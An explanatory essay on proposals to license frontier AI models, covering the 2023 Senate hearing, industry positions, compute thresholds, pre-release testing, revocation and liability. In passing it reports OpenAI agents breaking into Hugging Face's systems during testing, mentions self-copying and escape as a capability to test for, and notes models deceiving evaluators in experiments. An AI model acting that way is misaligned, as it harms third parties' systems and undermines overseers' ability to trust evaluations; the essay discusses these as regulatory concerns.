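# Licensing frontier AI models: how it would work, the arguments for and against, and why legislators asked which threat it would prevent

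## What a licence for frontier AI means and how the proposal arose

A licence for frontier AI is permission that a company must get from a public authority before it may train or release one of the most capable AI models. Airliners, new drugs and nuclear power stations already need similar approval before anyone may sell or run them. The proposal to treat AI the same way drew wide attention in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, presented it at a US Senate hearing. Congress has not enacted it.

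A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time of the hearing, was a frontier model then but no longer is. Legislators therefore have to define the term in a statute with a test that a company can apply to its own model.

One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running very large amounts of data through it. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute is attractive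 to anyone who wants to control training itself because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody can measure what a model is able to do until at least part of the training is over.

### What a developer may do if the government stays silent

People use "licence" loosely in this debate, often for any rule that an agency administers. A useful test is what a developer may do if it has submitted its paperwork and the government does not reply.

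A licensing law bars a company from an activity altogether unless it has a permit. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, calls a licence "an act of exclusion" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). A development licence covers training a model and a deployment licence covers releasing it, and a legislature could require either one without the other.

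Under the usual alternatives to a licence, a developer can proceed if the government does nothing. With registration, it files its details and goes ahead. With an audit, an outside examiner checks the model or the company, and work continues in the meantime unless the law makes passing a condition of release. Under liability rules, the developer releases the model at its own risk and pays damages if a court finds that it caused harm. An emergency stop is the closest to a licence in strength because an official can order a model off the market, but someone in government has to notice the danger and act in time.

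The labels can mislead. A register is effectively a licence if an agency may refuse to enter a company on it, while a licence that takes effect automatically after sixty days without a reply is closer to advance notice. AI is also subject to law where no licence is required. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman noted that many existing laws already apply to AI, including OpenAI's products.

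### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The hearing took place before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as the senior Republican. The committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

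In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government might require both a licence and a set of tests for the "development and release" of any model above a certain capability threshold. That wording covers both kinds of licence, for training and for release.

Altman gave more detail when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. He first proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the licence where necessary. He also proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he wanted independent experts to audit compliance, so that the company and the agency would not be the only judges.

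Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. He also agreed that the agency licensing AI should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on which models the law would cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest line to draw, though perhaps not the best, and that it would have to come down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a list of capabilities, and when pushed for examples he offered a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and a model that could help create novel biological agents. The first category is far broader than the second, because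 almost any fluent chatbot can influence somebody's beliefs.

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, told Altman she could not imagine a licensing scheme able to regulate "the vastness of this game-changing tool". She observed that a duty to label AI-generated images would not require licensing. Altman agreed. He said he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, rather than for what models could do in 2023. He was unsure how long reaching AGI would take. Most of the senators, though, had spent the morning on elections, song rights, local news and jobs.

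Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry's methods, also backed prior review, but his proposal amounts to a licence for deployment and not for development. He said research should continue. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before its maker may sell it. A developer would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. Marcus had in mind products that reach something like 100 million people.

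Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, was the dissenting witness. She argued for what the company calls "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI, most strictly where they can do the most damage, and not the technology itself. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she wrote that a wrench can help assemble a desk or build an airplane, but the rules for those products depend on their use and hardly at all on the wrench. Hirono doubted that this approach would work for a general-purpose model. The same tool can produce a joke or a piece of election fraud, and she did not see how rules based on use would distinguish between the two.

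Montgomery's position also softened under questioning. She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, but when he asked whether a company should need a licence to produce such tools, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes". Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, later asked whether she could envision the need for a specialised, nimble agency, and she said "absolutely".

Senators who liked the idea of an agency also had doubts about it. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep pace with the technology and needed a commission to do it, but he asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman said regulation might slow American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead, and might impose burdens that OpenAI could carry but a start-up could not. Marcus added that large firms might capture the regulator and use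 it to keep small ones out. Blumenthal, a prosecutor and state attorney general for most of his career, warned the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but if they lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them".

Hawley argued that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law leaves gaps. Hawley thought the threat of a lawsuit was powerful enough by itself.

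### Who took up the proposal, and who resisted it

Within weeks Microsoft, OpenAI's chief corporate backer, published a blueprint for AI regulation. Axios reported that it proposed a new agency to license "highly capable" foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Microsoft wanted licensing to cover only the few most advanced systems. It would have preferred to identify them by capability, but nobody had yet worked out how, so it suggested using computing power for the time being. Experts told Axios that more computing power does not necessarily bring more risk.

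Hawley came to support licensing soon after the hearing and included it in his own legislative framework. He described a mild version to Axios, consisting mostly of disclosure, with "some guardrails in order to get the license" and nothing so onerous that only the largest companies could comply. If disclosure were enough to earn the licence, his version would be close to registration and far from the reactor permit that Graham had in mind. Blumenthal also wanted a regime that smaller firms could manage, though he did not explain how. The two senators then proposed a joint framework under which, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, a federal agency would register the developers of advanced models, audit the models and issue the licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the framework before the same subcommittee on 12 September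 2023, and in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023) he called it "a strong and positive step".

IBM's position hardened after the hearing. In a newspaper article, Montgomery (2023) urged Congress to use the agencies it already had and "not create something new from scratch". IBM then told the White House science office that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", Axios reported. Google also preferred to rely on existing regulators. By 2024, according to Roll Call, an IBM vice-president was telling reporters that the task should fall to the courts, which would hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause.

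That last position is hard to reconcile with *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), where Montgomery asked for enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action", a right for individuals to sue under a statute. The two positions are consistent only if IBM meant ordinary common-law claims. Montgomery did say in those answers that the common law could deal with most questions of AI liability.

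### How OpenAI's position changed

Altman next testified in Congress two years later, on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how to beat China in AI. Fortune (2025) described the audience as largely friendly and deferential. Altman stressed that ill-considered regulation must not leave American AI "slowed down". He had named this danger to Welch in 2023 as one of two that a new agency would have to avoid, but then it was a caveat to his request for regulation rather than the point he pressed.

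By September 2026 OpenAI was again asking for binding rules. Two months earlier, during testing, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach and, in a letter of 9 September, called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had detected rogue behaviour. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported both the letter and OpenAI's proposal that Congress require testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the country needs "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does".

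That list keeps much of what Altman told Kennedy in 2023, including the standards and outside assessments, and "capability-based" repeats the preference he expressed to Ossoff. But it omits the agency that would issue and revoke licences. Unless the law also forbade release until a model had passed its tests, the 2026 proposal would let a developer proceed without government approval, which the 2023 proposal would not have allowed. The word "mandatory" does not settle whether approval is needed, because a law can require a company to test and report without giving any official the power to withhold permission. OpenAI has returned to supporting regulation but, on this evidence, not licensing.

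### The position in December 2026

No US federal law requires a licence to train or release an AI model, though the government does require one to sell advanced AI chips to China. The most prominent federal measure on the models themselves is a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September. Several states have passed their own AI laws, and members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should override them.

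The elections of 3 November changed who will write any such statute. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules, and reports that some lawmakers also want a "kill switch" for certain companies' systems. Licensing is not among these proposals, and AP found no clear consensus on which of them would make it into a final bill.

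Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and has objected to anything that might hold it back. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need the support of about thirty Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators just to get most bills past a filibuster, which senators can use to block a vote.

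## How a licensing regime would work, from application to revocation

Researchers and campaign groups have written the fullest accounts of how a licensing regime would work. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main choices. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The most detailed design is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for certifying new types of aircraft. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration whose approval a developer would need at each of a series of stages, from its first plans to the model's release.

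An imaginary company, Hobart, plans to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Active parameters are those the model uses on any given token; many large models leave most of their parameters idle at each step. At six operations per active parameter per token, the training takes about 6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁶, operations (FLOP).

### Who has to apply

Hobart begins by telling the agency how much compute it intends to use. Salvador sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, so Hobart must apply for a licence. He took the figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, and no model known at the time had exceeded it. Fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a particular use, counts towards the total, so Hobart could not avoid licensing by stopping just below the threshold and fine-tuning the model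 afterwards. The agency could also require an application for a smaller model if its design were unusual.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, would also license data centres and cloud providers with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations per second. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that capacity, and they cost about $3 million when each sold for $30,000. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need about eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Such a low threshold makes it hard to split a training run among many small sites, but universities and ordinary businesses that could never train a frontier model would also need licences. Biden's order and U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that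 did not pass, set the threshold for data centres at 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a data centre just under that capacity could train Hobart's model in less than two months.

A statute can also define the systems it covers by risk instead of compute. A bill that Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced in the New York State Legislature in October 2023 would license "high-risk advanced artificial intelligence systems". Its reintroduced version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, would also establish a code of ethical conduct and prohibit some systems. A definition by risk can cover a small but dangerous system that falls below any compute threshold, but developers cannot work out in advance whether the law applies to them, as Hobart can under a compute threshold with a multiplication. The bill has made little progress. LegiList's *A 3356* gives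 its last action as 7 January 2026, in the Assembly's science and technology committee. New York has meanwhile enacted a different law, the RAISE Act. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it is one of several state measures that centre on safety frameworks that developers write and publish.

Anderljung and colleagues point out that the licence could attach to the company instead of the model. The joint framework of Senators Blumenthal and Hawley leans towards this approach, since the conditions that Salvador quotes concern a company's procedures more than any particular model. A developer would qualify by maintaining programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. If the licence worked like a bank's, Hobart could qualify once and then release several models as long as its procedures stayed in order. That would be much quicker than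 Salvador's scheme, in which every new model above the line needs its own certificate. But a company with good procedures can still produce a dangerous model, and under a pure company licence no official would have to examine that model before it went on sale.

### Before training, before internal use or before release

A deployment licence is the more familiar kind and works like drug approval, where a company may make and study a compound in its laboratory before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for AI, because a model can do harm before its official release. A thief can copy it as soon as training ends. Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites. Developers also use models internally and give them to paid testers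 long before a launch, and they may never sell some models at all. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, which a deployment licence would not cover.

Requiring approval at the development stage is rarer. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and admit inspectors. In both cases, the research itself can hurt the public.

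The objection to licensing training is that it puts officials in charge of research, including safety research, when they have only forecasts to judge. Anderljung and colleagues partly agree. They would reserve licensing for activities that evidence suggests could cause large-scale harm and for which other rules seem inadequate, and they thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. Salvador suggests that a new regime could start by licensing only the release of models, then require approval for training once models become more attractive to steal.

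A statute that mentions only "training" and "release" would miss internal use, which falls between the two. Hobart could finish training a model and have thousands of copies work on its own research for a year before asking permission to sell anything. Salvador closes this gap by treating internal use as a form of deployment that needs its own approval, possibly with lighter requirements on matters such as bias, since only trusted staff would have access.

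Under the New York bill, the duty to apply would arise later, once the system is in active use in its intended setting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act (A8195) including licensing requirements*. Hobart could train and test the model for as long as it liked without a licence, unless the model fell under one of the bill's prohibitions.

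### What Hobart submits before it trains

Under Salvador's scheme, Hobart describes in its application the model's design, its training data and how the company plans to release it. Hobart includes a timetable of how many operations each stage of training will use. It also names the data centres it will use and shows that they are secure against the people likely to try to steal the model, which for a very capable model means foreign governments. Finally, it lists the safety measures for the training run, which must be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the one it expects.

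Most importantly, Hobart must predict, within a stated margin, how well the model will score on named tests at several points during training. Developers can attempt this using scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error falls as compute and data increase. A board of outside machine-learning experts and agency officials examines the predictions because they determine how much security and testing Hobart has to pay for. If Hobart predicts scores that are too high, it buys protection it does not need, but if the predictions are too low, it risks having an expensive training run halted partway through.

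Suppose Hobart predicts that its model will score between 50 and 60 per cent on a biology test halfway through training, and the model scores 75. Hobart then has to revise its later predictions and, if these are much higher, strengthen its security. If the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through, with large gains still expected, the board could stop the run. Checks during training give the agency a warning that a single examination at the end would not. But the warning depends on the quality of the forecasts, and Salvador concedes that scaling laws do not reliably predict abilities that appear suddenly.

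Other designs require less. ControlAI wants detailed plans for reducing risk, including a procedure for shutting the system down. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a developer show it can protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before a new run begins. An agency could check these documents faster than it could check Salvador's predictions, but it would learn less from them about the model Hobart was about to build.

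Hobart would probably pay for the review. ControlAI proposes a regulator funded by fees, which also fund part of the FDA's work. In 2024, $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the FDA budgeted for the safety of medical products came from the companies it regulates. The FDA collects from a very large industry, but an AI regulator with only a few frontier developers to charge would depend heavily on each one.

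### What counts as proof

While the model trains, Hobart and the agency agree on what the finished version must demonstrate. In aviation, these requirements can be very precise. A twin-engine airliner that has climbed 400 feet above the runway must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent, and the power supply for its emergency lights must last ten minutes. The FAA also writes special conditions for designs with novel features, including 32 for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft.

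Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for AI. Salvador wants each requirement to be specific and testable, and the list to be complete enough that a model which passes is safe to release. He considers completeness perhaps the greatest obstacle to his scheme, because engineers have had decades of crashes to learn from and AI developers have no such record.

Legislators can avoid writing the list by stating only a goal in the law. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare a rule that a developer must follow a named protocol to test for dangerous capabilities with a principle that frontier systems "should be safe and secure". A company knows what a rule requires, and a regulator can enforce it more easily, but rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A principle can still apply as technology changes, but it leaves the company less certain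 of what is required and gives the regulator more work. They recommend starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as knowledge improves. Their advice assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can tolerate the uncertainty.

That assumption about uncertainty is harder to accept for a licence than for ordinary regulation. If an inspector decides that Hobart's practices fall short of "safe and secure", Hobart can keep selling while it disputes the fine. If a licensing board decides the same, Hobart cannot sell the model at all, and it may not know what would change the board's mind. Specific rules therefore matter more in a licensing statute than in most others, but experts are least able to write them now.

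The answer need not be a plain yes or no. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four outcomes:

- If severe harm is extremely unlikely, the developer may release the model without special restrictions.
- If the tests find no severe risk but leave real doubt, the developer releases it under close watch, perhaps for twelve months, and keeps the parameters away from high-risk parties.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer must add safeguards, such as checks on customers' identity.
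- If the danger is severe and the developer cannot reduce it with enough confidence, it may not release the model and should consider deleting it.

One of their examples is an assistant that can help to design vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict the genetic make-up of viruses that escape vaccines. If Hobart's model were found to be similar, it would receive a licence with conditions. The assessors would also have to decide what to compare the model with. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without the model. Under that test, Hobart could defend a dangerous answer from its model by showing that the same information is available in a library.

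A licensing regime must also settle how sure the board has to be that a model is safe. For commercial space launches, the FAA limits the expected casualties from debris, toxic release and blast to 0.0001 per launch, or one in ten thousand launches. AI has no accident record from which to calculate such a figure. Some researchers would have the developer build a safety case and attach a probability to each claim in it. Salvador gives 99.7 per cent as an example. If a safety case rested on fifty independent claims, each 99.7 per cent certain, the chance that all fifty were true would be only 0.997⁵⁰, or about 86 per cent. The alternative is to require the developer to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and, in any case, below a plainly unacceptable level. This avoids false precision, but two honest boards could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

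### How the agency checks the evidence

Hobart would run most of the tests itself, as drug companies and aircraft manufacturers do. Its testers must try to bring out the model's worst behaviour with any method that future users will have. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, for example, the testers must fine-tune it too. The agency observes some tests and repeats a sample of them, preferably without telling Hobart which. Salvador would also give the agency full access to the model's parameters and let it build a collection of tests that developers have never seen.

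This keeps the agency small, but it relies heavily on the company's honesty. Anderljung and colleagues put more weight on outside experts, who need enough access, money and time to do more than a shallow check. The government could also run the main tests itself, which doesn't require licensing power.

If the model fails a requirement, Hobart can offer more evidence, retrain the model, or ask for a narrower licence. If it retrains the model, it must repeat a large sample of the tests. A narrower licence might allow a few hospitals to use a model that is unsafe for the general public. Salvador expects developers to prefer this option because they could sell the model for at least some uses without changing it.

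### How long the agency has

The FDA normally takes six to ten months to review a drug application, after clinical trials that can last up to a decade. The median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Even 11 months is a long time for an AI developer, because if algorithms improve threefold a year, a competitor starting at the end of that period could match Hobart's model with little more than a third of the compute.

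To save time, Salvador would have Hobart and the agency write the requirements during the months of training, with Hobart submitting each result as soon as it has one. Standard guidance on how to meet common requirements would speed up later applications, but the first applicants would not have it.

A statute also has to say what happens if the agency misses its deadline. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA sixty days to refuse a new drug, after which the manufacturer could sell it. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. Automatic approval protects companies from an idle or overloaded agency, but it can also let a dangerous model onto the market because the agency is short of staff. If a missed deadline counts as a refusal, a staff shortage can keep a model off the market without anyone having to justify it. ControlAI proposes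 automatic approval only for low-stakes cases, where a new application closely resembles one that has already been granted a licence. A legislature could also let the agency extend the deadline once, with written reasons, and let the company ask a court to order a decision if the agency misses the new deadline.

### Conditions and monitoring after release

Hobart's licence would list the ways it may offer the model, and any other way would be illegal. Given the virus problem, the agency might allow access only through Hobart's own servers, require identity checks for customers who want help with biology, and forbid downloads of the parameters. Salvador would also let the agency require an emergency shutdown procedure, outside monitoring, and security standards for the data centres where the model runs.

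ControlAI would also license the businesses that build on the model. A hospital software company using Hobart's model, for example, would have to declare its purpose and sector. ControlAI argues that a developer might otherwise get approval for one narrow use of a general-purpose model and escape the rules for every other sector. Automatic approval for similar products would reduce the burden, but a popular model can have thousands of business customers, and each would still have to file. Salvador would regulate only the model, so these businesses would not have to file.

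ControlAI would also ban some things outright, whatever the size of the model and whatever evidence a developer offers. For instance, AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, or improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, the ban on AI developing AI would outlaw current practice, because developers already use their models to write code for the next ones.

Salvador would require Hobart and the agency to repeat their tests after release, using the latest techniques, because a model can become more capable without any change to its parameters when someone invents a better way to prompt it or connects it to new tools. Hobart would also report incidents and near misses to a central database, and inspectors would visit the company.

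Legislators must also decide how to treat updates. The New York bill extends a developer's duty to every update, modification or expansion of a system. If each one needed fresh approval, Hobart might have to wait for permission to repair a safety fault. Salvador would have Hobart notify the agency and repeat some of the tests while the model stayed in service. He thinks licences need not expire because newer models soon replace old ones. A fixed term, however, would make Hobart prove its case again at renewal, instead of leaving the agency to find any problem as a permanent licence would.

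### Revocation and appeal

Suppose that eight months after release, outside researchers find a way round Hobart's safeguards and the model begins to give detailed help with dangerous viruses. In Salvador's scheme, the agency can fine Hobart or suspend or revoke its certificate. The FAA used a similar power in early 2024, when it grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspectors had checked the aircraft. ControlAI would let a board of experts order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application.

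If the model runs only on Hobart's servers, the company can turn it off in minutes. But if Hobart has released an open-weight model, revocation achieves very little, because the agency can forbid further distribution but cannot retrieve the copies people already have. Approving the release of an open-weight model is therefore effectively final, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence first.

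Some proposals add emergency powers. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. A critic wrote that those powers could last six months, but the Center's director, Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. This limit would let officials act before they had complete evidence, while requiring a politician who answers to voters to take responsibility soon afterward. The Center's list of its bills, *Model Legislation*, presents the 2025 successor chiefly as a set of testing requirements.

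Hobart could appeal under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs most federal agencies. Before an agency revokes a licence, it must normally give written notice and a chance to put things right, but it can skip this step if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public safety requires it. A court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal powers. Judges do not usually repeat the scientific assessment, so a board that explains its reasons and follows its procedures will often win. Unless the statute provides for a fast appeal, overturning a refusal could take two years, and by then the model may be obsolete.

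### How drugs, aircraft and reactors differ from AI

Gary Marcus compared AI licensing to drug approval before the Senate in 2023. Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company and makes it test more than it otherwise would. But the FDA can rely on trials with thousands of patients, each of whom takes a known dose of an unchanging substance for a stated condition. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, rejects the comparison with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue, in a passage Salvador quotes, that AI does not fit a "world of large samples and well-defined risks". A general-purpose model has no single intended use. A drug's side effects also fall mostly on the people who take it, and doctors can count those effects, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

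Salvador prefers aviation as a model because aircraft are developed in a similar way to AI systems, with a company spending heavily on a design, building a prototype and testing it before sale. The FAA can also handle novel designs by issuing special conditions. He credits the system with an excellent record of just two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to the time he wrote. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, and it predates the January 2025 collision over Washington that killed 67. A deeper problem with the comparison is that engineers understand why a wing holds and can calculate the load at which it will break, while researchers cannot yet explain most of what a large model does. In some experiments, models have also deceived the people evaluating them, whereas a wing performs the same whether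 or not an inspector is present.

Nuclear power, which Lindsey Graham used as a comparison, has the closest equivalent to separate licences for development and deployment. Under the older of its two procedures, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first grants a permit to build a plant and later a licence to run it. But a half-trained model may already be worth stealing, while a half-built reactor contains no fuel and cannot melt down. A model, unlike a reactor, can also be copied onto a portable drive. Critics of licensing cite nuclear power too, because few American companies have built reactors in recent decades. Salvador accepts that regulation added to the delay but notes that it may not be the only cause of the industry's decline, since electricity generation as a whole had stagnated.

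The lack of accident data and scientific understanding makes it harder for an agency to know when to approve a model. But deciding before release is also more important, because models are easy to copy, so an error is hard to reverse.

### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. The best language model of 2021, Google DeepMind's Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, Mistral-7B, with 7 billion, outscored it on a widely used test of general knowledge. Salvador cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year.

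If algorithms improve by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ FLOP to do what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The table shows the result for *g* = 3, which is close to the estimate Salvador cites, and for *g* = 6.

| Years from now | Improvement of 3 times a year | Improvement of 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
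| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Training Hobart's model takes nearly twice the threshold's compute, but at the slower rate a rival could match it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after about six and a half months, possibly before Hobart had finished its own tests. After three years the rival would need about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below ControlAI's lower threshold.

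Computing power per dollar also doubles roughly every two years, or grows 1.4 times a year. Together with better algorithms, this cuts the cost of training a model with a given capability to about a quarter each year. Salvador cites a projection that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the 10²⁶ threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030.

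The agency therefore has reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. As cheaper chips allow more companies to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, raising the threshold would keep the number of applications manageable, but better algorithms put dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller training runs, which only a lower threshold would catch. Salvador would let the agency adjust the figure and create tiers, so that a smaller model might need only a short report while the largest went through the full process. Tiers would spread the work more sensibly, but the conflict would remain, because by the end of the decade the lowest tier might have to include anyone with a few chips.

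Capability tests address the problem more directly, because a model that can help make a weapon is dangerous however little compute it took to train. ControlAI would combine compute thresholds with benchmarks of general intelligence. But capability tests come too late to decide who needs permission to start training, so they work better as a second check. Compute would determine who must apply before training, and any developer whose model reached a capability threshold would have to apply before using or releasing it. Small developers would then have to test their own models to learn whether the law covered them.

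The other fix is to aim the rules at large companies rather than at models, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed in 2025. The law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI development each year. Better algorithms make a compute threshold less effective, but not a spending threshold, because leading developers tend to spend what they save on larger models. The rules would also cover what Hobart does between launches, including internal use. But they would miss a small company that reproduces Hobart's model three years later at a fraction of the cost.

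The choice between these repairs depends on whether a capability remains as dangerous after society has had time to prepare for it. If the main risk comes from capabilities that no model has had before, a company threshold covers the few developers likely to produce them, and it matters less if others catch up once society has prepared. If a model that can help create a pandemic is just as dangerous in 2029 as in 2026, the law has to cover ever smaller developers as they gain that capability, and a licensing regime designed for a handful of companies would have to police thousands.

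## The case for approval before release

Most companies can sell a product without permission, and they pay damages if it hurts someone. Supporters of licensing argue that frontier AI should be treated differently because some of the harm could not be undone or compensated, and developers would bear only a fraction of it. They also expect developers to produce better evidence of safety if they cannot sell a model without it, and they add that a licence can require a company to protect its model from theft.

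### Harm that no payment can repair

American drug approval grew out of a disaster of this kind. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons. Congress passed a new drug law in 1938. A toxicity test before the sale would have prevented the deaths, whereas a court could only have made Massengill compensate the families afterwards.

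An open-weight model is harder to recall than the poisoned sulfanilamide, because inspectors could not collect the copies. But a laboratory found the poison as soon as it tested the drug, whereas nobody has a test that reliably shows a frontier model to be safe. Irreversible harm makes early review more valuable only if reviewers can spot the danger.

Most of the harm AI does is reversible. A company can compensate a customer for bad financial advice, and it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. The argument for approval before release is strongest for models that could help someone kill large numbers of people, and for open-weight releases. It would justify a licence for every large model only if nobody could tell beforehand which ones were dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues think this is often the case, since dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed.

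### Why the threat of damages might not be enough

A developer collects the revenue from its model, but a serious failure could hurt millions of people who never bought it. The usual remedy is ex post liability, a legal responsibility to pay for harm after it happens. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without an official specifying which ones. Anyone who wants licensing in addition to liability has to show when liability would fail to create that incentive.

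In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out general conditions for choosing between the two systems, long before anyone applied them to AI. He compared the systems on four points: whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

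Companies usually understand their products better than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability to licensing. A regulator who knows less than the maker will demand some useless precautions and miss others that matter. OpenAI knows far more about its models than any official does, but this is a weaker argument against licensing if the developer doesn't know what its model can do either. An agency that saw test results from every leading company might eventually notice dangers that no single company could, though it would need several years and a good staff.

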